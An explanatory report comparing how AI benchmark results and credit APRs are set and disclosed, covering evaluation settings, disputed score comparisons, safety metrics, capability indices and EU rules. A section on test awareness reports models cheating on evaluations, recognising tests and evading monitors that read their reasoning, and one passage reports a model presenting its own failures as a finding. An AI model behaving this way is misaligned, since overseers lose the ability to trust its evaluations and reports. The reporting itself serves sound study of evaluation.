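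The FCA published its first decisions on 20 November 2026, in policy statement PS26/24. It removed several rules on wording, mostly from 23 November, as Business Quarter's *FCA simplifies rules for consumer credit advertising* (2026) describes. A lender that gives every customer the same APR no longer has to call it "representative", which should make it easier to recognise a rate that is certain. Lenders whose rates vary must still follow the representative APR rules. The FCA left wider questions about cost disclosure to separate work and would have to consult again before raising the 51% threshold or requiring lenders to state a maximum.

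## How much do AI evaluation results change with the test settings?

An AI developer can often raise a score just by changing the elicitation setting, whereas a lender has to work around the legal rules to lower an APR without cutting the price. OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five of the measures changed within about three hours. OpenAI explained that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the test run. Some settings do change scores by about that much, but others can triple a score.

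### Prompt, answer format and access

The prompt gives the model its task and often prescribes the form of the answer. The form matters because a scoring program may look for the answer in one particular place and mark a correct answer wrong if it appears elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, compared four widely used programs for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Two of the prompts told the model to think step by step, and two didn't. The programs also had different default temperatures. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.)

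Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an openly available OpenAI model, and got average scores between 74% and 80% on 198 GPQA questions. With so few questions, this spread could be due to chance, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Most of the GPQA scores that developers reported also closely matched Epoch AI's reruns. Prompt wording therefore seems to matter little for current models on a simple test, although it mattered more for older ones.

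The way testers reach the model can matter more. They usually send the questions over the internet to a company that hosts the model, and Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, differed by 23 percentage points between MiniMax's own interface and the standard one.

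### Number of attempts and choice of answer

A tester who wants a pass@5 score could give the model exactly five attempts at each task, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to run a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. The tester then calculates how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

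C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%, while pass@1 is 20%. The tester repeats this calculation for every problem and averages the results. Using the observed 20% in the formula for independent attempts gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average, especially when n is small.

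Pass@k suits tasks where the user can recognise a success, such as writing a program that either runs or doesn't. Someone who asks a mathematics question usually can't tell which of ten answers is right. For such questions, testers can use consensus scoring, written cons@k, which scores only the most common of k answers. This helps a model whose mistakes are scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, so that its pass@64 is close to 100%. If its wrong answers vary widely, the right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 attempts, but if they are all the same, that wrong answer will almost always win.

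Many attempts can also uncover successes that a single run would miss. Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by several models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems, and found that 57% of the 290 problems had been solved at least once. In an ordinary test on the same number of problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The 57% is not any single model's score, but it suggests how much extra attempts can raise a result.

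### The Grok 3 charts

In February 2025, xAI announced its Grok 3 models. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students that had come out a week before the announcement. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart compared scores from 64 attempts with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows the figures that Data Phoenix reported.

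| Model | One attempt | Consensus of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 86.6% | not given |

o3-mini scores higher than both Grok models when each model gets one attempt, but lower than both when the Grok models get 64 attempts and o3-mini still gets one. The order of the two Grok models also depends on the number of attempts.

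Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had only done what OpenAI does. OpenAI had mixed the two kinds of score in a chart, but it gave the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with a single attempt. This made OpenAI's claim stronger, because the extra attempts helped the model that lost. xAI gave the extra attempts to the models it wanted to win.

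The company said in its announcement that the 93.3% came from cons@64, and it also published the single-attempt scores. But Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* pointed out that readers had no exact details of what the shaded parts of the bars meant or how much computing each result took. Sixty-four attempts take roughly 64 times as much computing as one. The published numbers were accurate, but they did not support the claim that Grok 3 was better at the competition than o3-mini.

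This kind of test has since become too easy for the best models. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* lists a best score of 100% on a similar set of mock AIME problems, on which Grok 3 mini scored 78%. Epoch AI now considers many of the classic science, mathematics and coding benchmarks saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too close to the maximum to show which model is better.

### Tools and scaffold

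A model with tools can run a calculation or search the web instead of relying on what it learned in training. Scientific American reported in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. A version that ran several agents together reached 44.4%. Web search can inflate such gains, because the model may find the test questions and their answers online. Epoch AI notes that testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites to prevent this.

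The scaffold determines which tools the model has and what it sees and remembers. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 faults in real software. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the open Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It considers the scaffold the most important choice testers make in setting up such a benchmark.

Memory had an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The score reflects how many moves the model needs compared with people. The official scaffold discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the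 old record raised the same model's score on the same public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had kept its scaffold simple to test every company's model under the same conditions. OpenAI argued that its own settings were closer to what customers use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can switch on but ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This is a sensible distinction, but it leaves two legitimate scores for the same model, and ARC Prize now publishes both.

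### Reasoning and computing budget

Many models let users set how much the model reasons before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested this setting together with the scaffold. The provider's scaffold in the table keeps Astra's reasoning between moves and compresses long records.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
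| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 45 points more at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort, but effort made almost no difference with the provider's scaffold. The effect of effort on this benchmark therefore can't be given as a single number of points, because it depends on the scaffold. On the standard scaffold, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, and the low-effort run cost more (about $38,000) than the maximum-effort run (about $26,000).

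ARC Prize's headline compares the best score on each scaffold, 62.7% and 99.9%. This slightly overstates the scaffold's effect, because the first score is from maximum effort and the second from high effort. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. OpenAI also reports the best score across effort levels. According to Forlini, a note in the Astra announcement described scores as "the maximum at any effort". The highest of six results partly reflects luck, although luck can have added only a point or two on the provider's scaffold.

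Testers can also limit the budget directly, by capping the number of tokens (fragments of words a model reads and writes). In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit for each FrontierMath attempt from 100,000 tokens to 1 million, after models had increasingly begun to run out. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the change needs to know about it, but Reuel and colleagues found no reported token limit for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their audit.

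Even the computer the model works on can change the result. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives models practical tasks to complete by typing commands, which often involves installing and running other software. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic gave the same Claude model the same tasks and scaffold, but varied the memory and processing power allowed across six settings. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

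Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended allowance mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Beyond that, the model began to succeed with methods that had previously needed too much memory to run. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Companies often announce leads of less than 3 points on such tests, but Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of them unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

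### Missing tasks and faulty answer keys

A score also depends on which tasks the testers count. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties that Epoch AI describes. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Missing tasks distort a score more when they are the hard ones. In April 2025 ARC Prize ran o3 at high effort on 100 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark, and received only 37 answers. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 82% accuracy on those 37. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the answers that arrived first were more often correct and other models also tended to fail the missing puzzles.

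Errors in problems or their grading can also change scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a grading error in one FrontierMath problem and a wording error in another. Both problems were in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, which then had 48 private problems. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right after the corrections, which raised its score by up to 4.2 percentage points. Some benchmarks use a second AI model to grade answers or play a customer, and the choice of that model can change the score noticeably.

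### OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results for o3

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and said it had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath benchmark, when most rival models solved about 2%. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on the livestream that this took "aggressive" computing settings. Four months later, OpenAI released o3 to the public, and Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested it. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025.

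Epoch AI had not taken part in OpenAI's tests and could only suggest reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power. The problem sets also differed: OpenAI's had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. The extra problems probably don't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved at least 45. If the larger set included all 180, those 45 would give o3 a score of at least 15%, even if it had failed every added problem.

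The model itself had also changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that customers could not buy as much computing as the December version had used. In ARC Prize's tests on ARC-AGI-1, the December version had scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit. The public version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

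Both FrontierMath scores may therefore be correct. OpenAI could achieve 25% in its own laboratory, while a customer would get a score closer to 10%. OpenAI would have avoided much of the dispute by publishing a second score in December, measured with the computing budget it intended to offer customers.

OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark made people more suspicious. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and has the solutions to all but 50. This access would make cheating easier, but the differences in model, budget and problem set can plausibly explain the gap without cheating.

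The disputed scores cannot be compared with current ones because the benchmark has changed. An audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed much the same, so the errors matter less to anyone who used the old version only to rank models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at the time, with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4.

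Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September. In the same announcement, OpenAI changed the score of Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78%, and then to 83%. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so Fable 5.1's scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved, and a difference of four problems changes a score by about ten points. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a new test, announced on 1 September 2026, of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August. The model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, so the budget is now part of the test's definition.

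### Extra training and safeguards

Before running a test, a developer can train the model on similar examples. This may be a way to inflate the score, but it can also be a reasonable precaution, for instance when a regulator wants to know what a determined group could make the model do with further training. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the December version of o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. It had not trained the public version directly on that dataset. The December version scored 35 points higher at the lower computing level, but the difference can't be attributed to training alone, because the model and the amount of computing also differed.

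Sometimes a company reports a score from a version of its model that the public can't use. In 2025 Meta faced reports that it had boosted its Llama 4 results by testing an internal version. Meta denied the reports, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

Versions of a model can also differ in their safeguards, which include training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block its answers. Suppose a model without safeguards correctly answers 70 of 100 test questions about a dangerous subject. With safeguards, it refuses 60 of the questions, regardless of whether it could answer them correctly, and gets 70% of the other 40 right, so its score is 28%. The 28% describes what a user can get from the product without trying to get around the safeguards. The 70% is the relevant figure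 if somebody steals the model or finds a way past the safeguards. A report that gives only the lower figure understates how many of the questions the model is able to answer.

Refusals can also lower scores on tests unrelated to danger. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, models that refuse less have an advantage, although Interconnects says nobody knows how large it is.

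### Why safety results move too

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and it depends on how hard testers try to get an answer. The pass@k formula works here too, with c as the number of attempts in which the model answers. Suppose testers make the same harmful request 20 times and the model refuses 19 times, for a refusal rate of 95%. The formula applied to the same 20 attempts gives someone who tries ten times a 50% chance of getting at least one answer, because C(19, 10) is half of C(20, 10).

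Real attackers may do better than this, because they can learn from each refusal and change their approach. The result therefore also depends on the testers' skill, time, and knowledge of the safeguards, and on which requests they choose. A refusal rate of 99% after an afternoon of simple requests is weaker evidence of safety than 95% after a month of work by specialists. A model that refuses everything would score 100%, so testers need to check how often it refuses harmless questions.

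Other measures of behaviour are just as sensitive. The first version of the Astra announcement gave the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. OpenAI changed it to 2% the same afternoon and later changed it back. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back at the same time. Because both models' rates moved together, a change in the test or the grading is a likelier cause than chance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on Astra did not give the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't judge how precise the rate is. The standard error of a 4.2% rate would be about 0.9 percentage points with 500 items but only 0.2 with 10,000.

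More effort usually raises a model's score on a capability test, which makes the developer look good, but it tends to uncover more failures in a safety test. A developer that tries hard on capability tests and only a little on safety tests can therefore publish accurate results that are flattering on both.

A score on a test of dangerous capabilities can be both an advertisement and a warning. In its announcement, OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the company's internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and later changed the figure to 11.5%. OpenAI then told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a level of reasoning that it doesn't sell. Here again, a customer needs the lower figure, while a government worried about theft of the model needs the higher one.

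## Can AI results be reduced to one figure as credit costs can?

Lenders once had several defensible ways to state the cost of a loan, until legislators chose one as the standard. That cost can be calculated from the loan's contract. AI scores are harder to standardise because they come from experiments, and people disagree about what those experiments measure.

### Two models at 30%

Suppose models A and B both score 30% on a benchmark with one attempt per task. Model A has a 30% chance of solving each task. Model B always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With ten independent attempts at each task, model A solves about 97% of them at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and model B still solves 30%.

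No formula can turn the single-attempt score into the ten-attempt score, because the 30% could come from either pattern.

A record of every attempt would show the difference between models A and B, but only up to the number of attempts the developer made. A model that fails a task ten times out of ten may have no chance of solving it, or it may have a 5% chance on each attempt, since a model with a 5% chance fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time. A hundred attempts would usually distinguish the two cases, because a model with a 5% chance would succeed at least once over 99% of the time.

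Rerunning an AI test is inconvenient but often possible. Epoch AI, for example, routinely runs most models 16 times on some benchmarks. But an outsider can repeat a test only with access to the same model, and developers don't sell every version they test. A borrower, by contrast, can check an APR years after the lender has withdrawn the product.

### A bigger budget can change the winner

Now add model C, which always solves the same 40% of the tasks and never solves the others.

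| Model | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30% chance on every task | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |
| B: always solves the same 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C: always solves the same 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Model C leads model A by 10 points with one attempt and trails it by 11 with two, so whoever sets the number of attempts for a common test also decides which model wins. The ranking can also reverse with a different computing budget, if one model makes good use of extra time and another doesn't. The dispute over xAI's Grok 3 charts was about such a reversal.

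Which of two loans is cheaper can also depend on how much the customer owes. One credit card might charge a €30 annual fee and 15% interest, and another no fee and 20% interest. Someone who owes €1,500 for a whole year pays €255 on the card with the fee and €300 on the other. Someone who owes €300 pays €75 on the card with the fee and €60 on the other. Under the EU's default assumptions, with a limit of €1,500 repaid monthly over a year, the card with the fee has the lower APR (about 20.7%, against 21.9%). By choosing these assumptions, the EU's rule-makers also chose which card ranks first, and that card costs more for customers with small debts.

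This weakens the objection to a common AI test, but doesn't remove it. A customer who expects to owe €300 can redo the calculation in a minute, but a company that expects to give a model two attempts and a small budget can't work out from the official score how well the model would do.

### No agreed unit

Officials argued for years about whether the US mortgage APR should include title insurance, but they never had to decide how to weigh it against interest, because both are measured in dollars. AI testers have no such common unit, so they have to decide both which abilities to count and how much weight to give each one.

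A benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026 shows how open this choice is. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain that they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They included chip design, quantitative trading, law, biology and seven other fields because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the best models earn a high return. They think it is a mistake to weight a general benchmark by each industry's share of the economy. That view is reasonable for an investor, but a labour ministry that wants to know how many jobs AI could affect would probably want the weighting they reject.

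One could try to restore a common unit by measuring capability in money. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, considers this the least bad option, since what customers will pay for a better model at least shows what the improvement is worth to them. But he also notes that economic effects follow test results only loosely. Prices depend on subsidies and competition. Useful software may spread only years after a model could have powered it, so a regulator can't wait for the economic figures before judging a new model.

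Money is even less useful as a common unit for safety results. Suppose a new version of a model refuses more requests for help with weapons but invents more medical facts. A single safety score would have to weigh the first change against the second, and nobody has a rate for converting one into the other.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is said to measure. A mathematics benchmark with clear questions and a correct answer key may still mainly measure how well a model does on short problems with a single numerical answer. If so, its score is accurate but is weak evidence of whether the model could help a mathematician.

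Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that designers of AI tests often work without any formal notion of validity, reliability or calibration. It points out that an average score gives little information about why a model succeeds or how its abilities carry over outside the test. Many benchmarks have more basic problems. In October 2026 Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four.

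*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work models can do. Benchmark designers often aim to separate the newest models from older ones, not to compare models with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

The consequences depend on what readers want to conclude. Lewis gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test. The first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. An imperfect test can support a ranking even if it is a very poor measure of the size of the gap. This is a fair defence of benchmarks, because most borrowers also use the APR only to rank loans. The defence is weaker for safety. A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to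 release needs to know how dangerous it is, not just that it is safer than a rival's model.

An APR can also be the wrong measure for a particular borrower, as the FCA's loans at 600% and 1,300% showed. But a borrower who cares about the total repayable can find that figure in the same contract, whereas a company can't tell from a mathematics score whether a model can do its accounts.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

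When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, and Latent Space called the test completely saturated. Epoch AI corrected some of the problems between those dates, but the corrections explain very little of the rise. The audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Even if those errors had hidden every correct answer to the faulty problems, a model that scored 5% would have scored only about 9% on a corrected test.

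Testers have to replace a benchmark once it is saturated, and Epoch AI puts a benchmark's useful life at one to three years. The United States has kept its basic APR method since 1968, and the EU still uses the formula it adopted in 1990. Lenders have found ways around both, but improvements in loans have never made either one useless.

Harder tests are available, at least for now. The best model scored just 12% on GDPx when it came out. But a regulator who replaces the test every year or two can't tell whether this year's models are more capable or more dangerous than last year's, unless some models have scores on both the old and the new test. Statisticians can use those scores to link the two scales, as examiners link this year's school exam to last year's. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this idea.

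### When the model can tell it is a test

Calculating a loan's APR does not change the payments. A lender may rewrite the contract to get a better figure, but the customer then borrows on the new terms. An AI model, however, can behave differently when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use, so a good safety score might describe only its behaviour during tests.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, checked whether GPT-5's test results were misleading. METR used another AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out during the tests. The review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, but it found many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

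Newer models have made such checks harder. A system card is a developer's account of a new model's tests and risks. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Signs of awareness make a model's good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, though they don't prove that it would behave worse.

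Publishing one fixed test for every developer could make this worse. A model may learn what the official test looks like from its training data, and a developer can prepare the model for it. Evaluators can keep the questions secret, as Epoch AI does with most of FrontierMath, but then outsiders can't check the score from public documents as they can check an APR.

### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon is an attempt to express AI capability in a familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR's David Rein discusses in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026), was 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model has an even chance at a task that takes a skilled person that long, not that it can work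 alone for nearly five hours.

METR arrives at the figure in four steps:

1. It pays people with relevant expertise to do each task and records how long they take.
2. It runs the model on the same tasks and records which ones it completes.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

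The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t))), where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so if a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 20% of 48-hour tasks, the curve gives it an 80% success rate on 3-hour tasks. For someone who needs 80% reliability, the model's horizon is therefore 3 hours.

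The error range is large, particularly for the best models. Lewis finds that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes, so a few lucky successes can lengthen the horizon considerably. The range widens further when a model can do nearly all the tasks, because few are hard enough to show where it starts to fail. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete for this kind of reason. METR has since added harder tasks, and in November it reported that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on them.

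The same difficulty affects a related measure, the time horizon for tasks that a model does without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and concludes that a reliable figure will need new, longer tasks. An APR with a comparable range would be quoted as between 8% and 60%.

A task's length in hours depends on whose time METR records. According to Lewis, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside experts on tasks taken from METR's code, so a task that took the outsiders two hours took people who knew the code about 12 minutes. METR has to choose whose time to use, much as a legislator has to choose a default credit limit, and the choice can change the result tenfold.

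The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon for doing better, whereas cutting a fee never raises a loan's APR. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks. Lewis reports that its time horizon would have been about 25% lower if it had completed them all, because a perfect record on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. Even the evidence from software should make them cautious. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of working programmers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

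### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index takes a different approach, borrowed from educational testing. Examiners can compare pupils who sat different exams if enough of the exams have pupils in common. Epoch AI does the same with models and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its score on the index, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model at 150 on the index should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

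Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores it has collected. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale gives to the freezing and boiling points of water. So a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than a model at 130, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a score means nothing on its own.

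Each score comes with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the AI model's capability if the statistical model is right. Since November 2026, Epoch AI has also been able to state how likely it is that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. These probabilities assume that the index measures capability, so they leave out any doubt about the choice of benchmarks.

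That choice can change which model ranks first. Soon after Astra's release, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the general index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A software company that relied on the general index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering. The general index is also no guide to some risks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index.

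Scores also change when the model has not, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, whereas another lender's new loan never raises an existing loan's APR. By October Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166, and by November Astra had risen from 166 to 169. A change in the statistical method may account for part of Astra's rise, although it moved the stronger models by only about one point on average. The two models stayed in the same order, but a rule for models scoring above 165, for example, would have covered Fable 5.1 in October but not in September.

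Lewis's deeper objection is that Epoch AI's equation, rather than the data, sets the distances between models. A different curve would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. In one comparison, the usual curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores, and a much simpler curve made of straight lines explained 86.8%. The index and the time horizon also conflict on how fast AI is progressing. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth on the index appears as exponential growth in the time horizon. Taken literally, the time horizons imply that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) was larger than all the progress in AI before Opus 4.5.

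Lewis is right that neither scale can settle how fast AI is improving. His objection matters less for comparing models, because a buyer mostly needs them ranked in the right order. The US and EU formulas also put very different gaps between the same loans, and borrowers can use either to compare them.

### A tie on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has tested whether its index ranks models correctly for its own work. In October 2026 Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%, although Astra was almost certainly the more capable by the index.

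The reverse happened a month later, when two models with similar index scores performed very differently on Epoch AI's work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then averaged 65% on tasks from that work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the standard for employees on any task. Some of the 17-point gap may be luck, because there were so few tasks and people graded them by hand. But a manager at Epoch AI who chose between the two by index score would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.2, which did much better.

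In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on another composite, while calling it bad at software engineering. Three careful summaries of the same two models in one month thus produced a tie, a clear win for Fable 5.2 and a first place for GPT-6.2 Astra. These results don't contradict each other, because the summaries count different work.

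Even the 65%, which is the share of the grading criteria that the model's work met, depends on how the testers count. Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks in October if an employee had submitted them. In one, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment produced no answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. If the testers had given credit only for work they could use unchanged, both leading models would have scored zero. Some testers do score this way. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes a document analysis test on which a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, and Astra led with 33.2%. Partial credit is better for tracking progress, but someone deciding whether to hand over a job would learn more from an all-or-nothing score.

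### The APR is a convention too

Supporters of a single AI figure can fairly reply that critics hold it to a standard the APR has never met. The legal calculation of the APR uses an assumed credit limit that may match no actual customer's, and it leaves out some compulsory fees. Yet people in the FCA's experiment compared ordinary loans far better when both had an APR than when each had a different measure.

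A reference protocol would let readers compare results even while they argued about what the benchmark measured, which is a good reason not to wait for a perfect test or a theory of intelligence. Such comparisons would already be better than charts in which each company picks its own setting.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of one overall figure for capability or safety. The APR's assumptions mostly stand in for unknown details of how a customer will use the credit, whereas the weights in an AI index determine what counts as capability. A cardholder whose balance differs from the assumed €1,500 can enter the real balance in the formula and get the exact cost. A company whose work differs from the benchmarks has to give the models its own tasks and have its staff grade the results, as Epoch AI did.

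## What must AI developers report now?

No binding rule in the EU, California or New York requires AI developers to test their models under a common setting or publish a common figure. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to test them and document how. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027. So these laws use only the first of the three remedies (disclosure of settings, a common setting and a single number), and the state laws require little detail about settings. Official guidance and voluntary reporting schemes call for more detail, but developers don't have to follow them.

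### The EU AI Act

The Act's rules on general-purpose models cover AI models that can do many tasks. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which means risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

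The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers don't have to use a common setting, though. The Article names no protocol or tool, and an annex to the Act lets developers report results from other methods as well as from public protocols, so a developer can comply using a test it designed itself.

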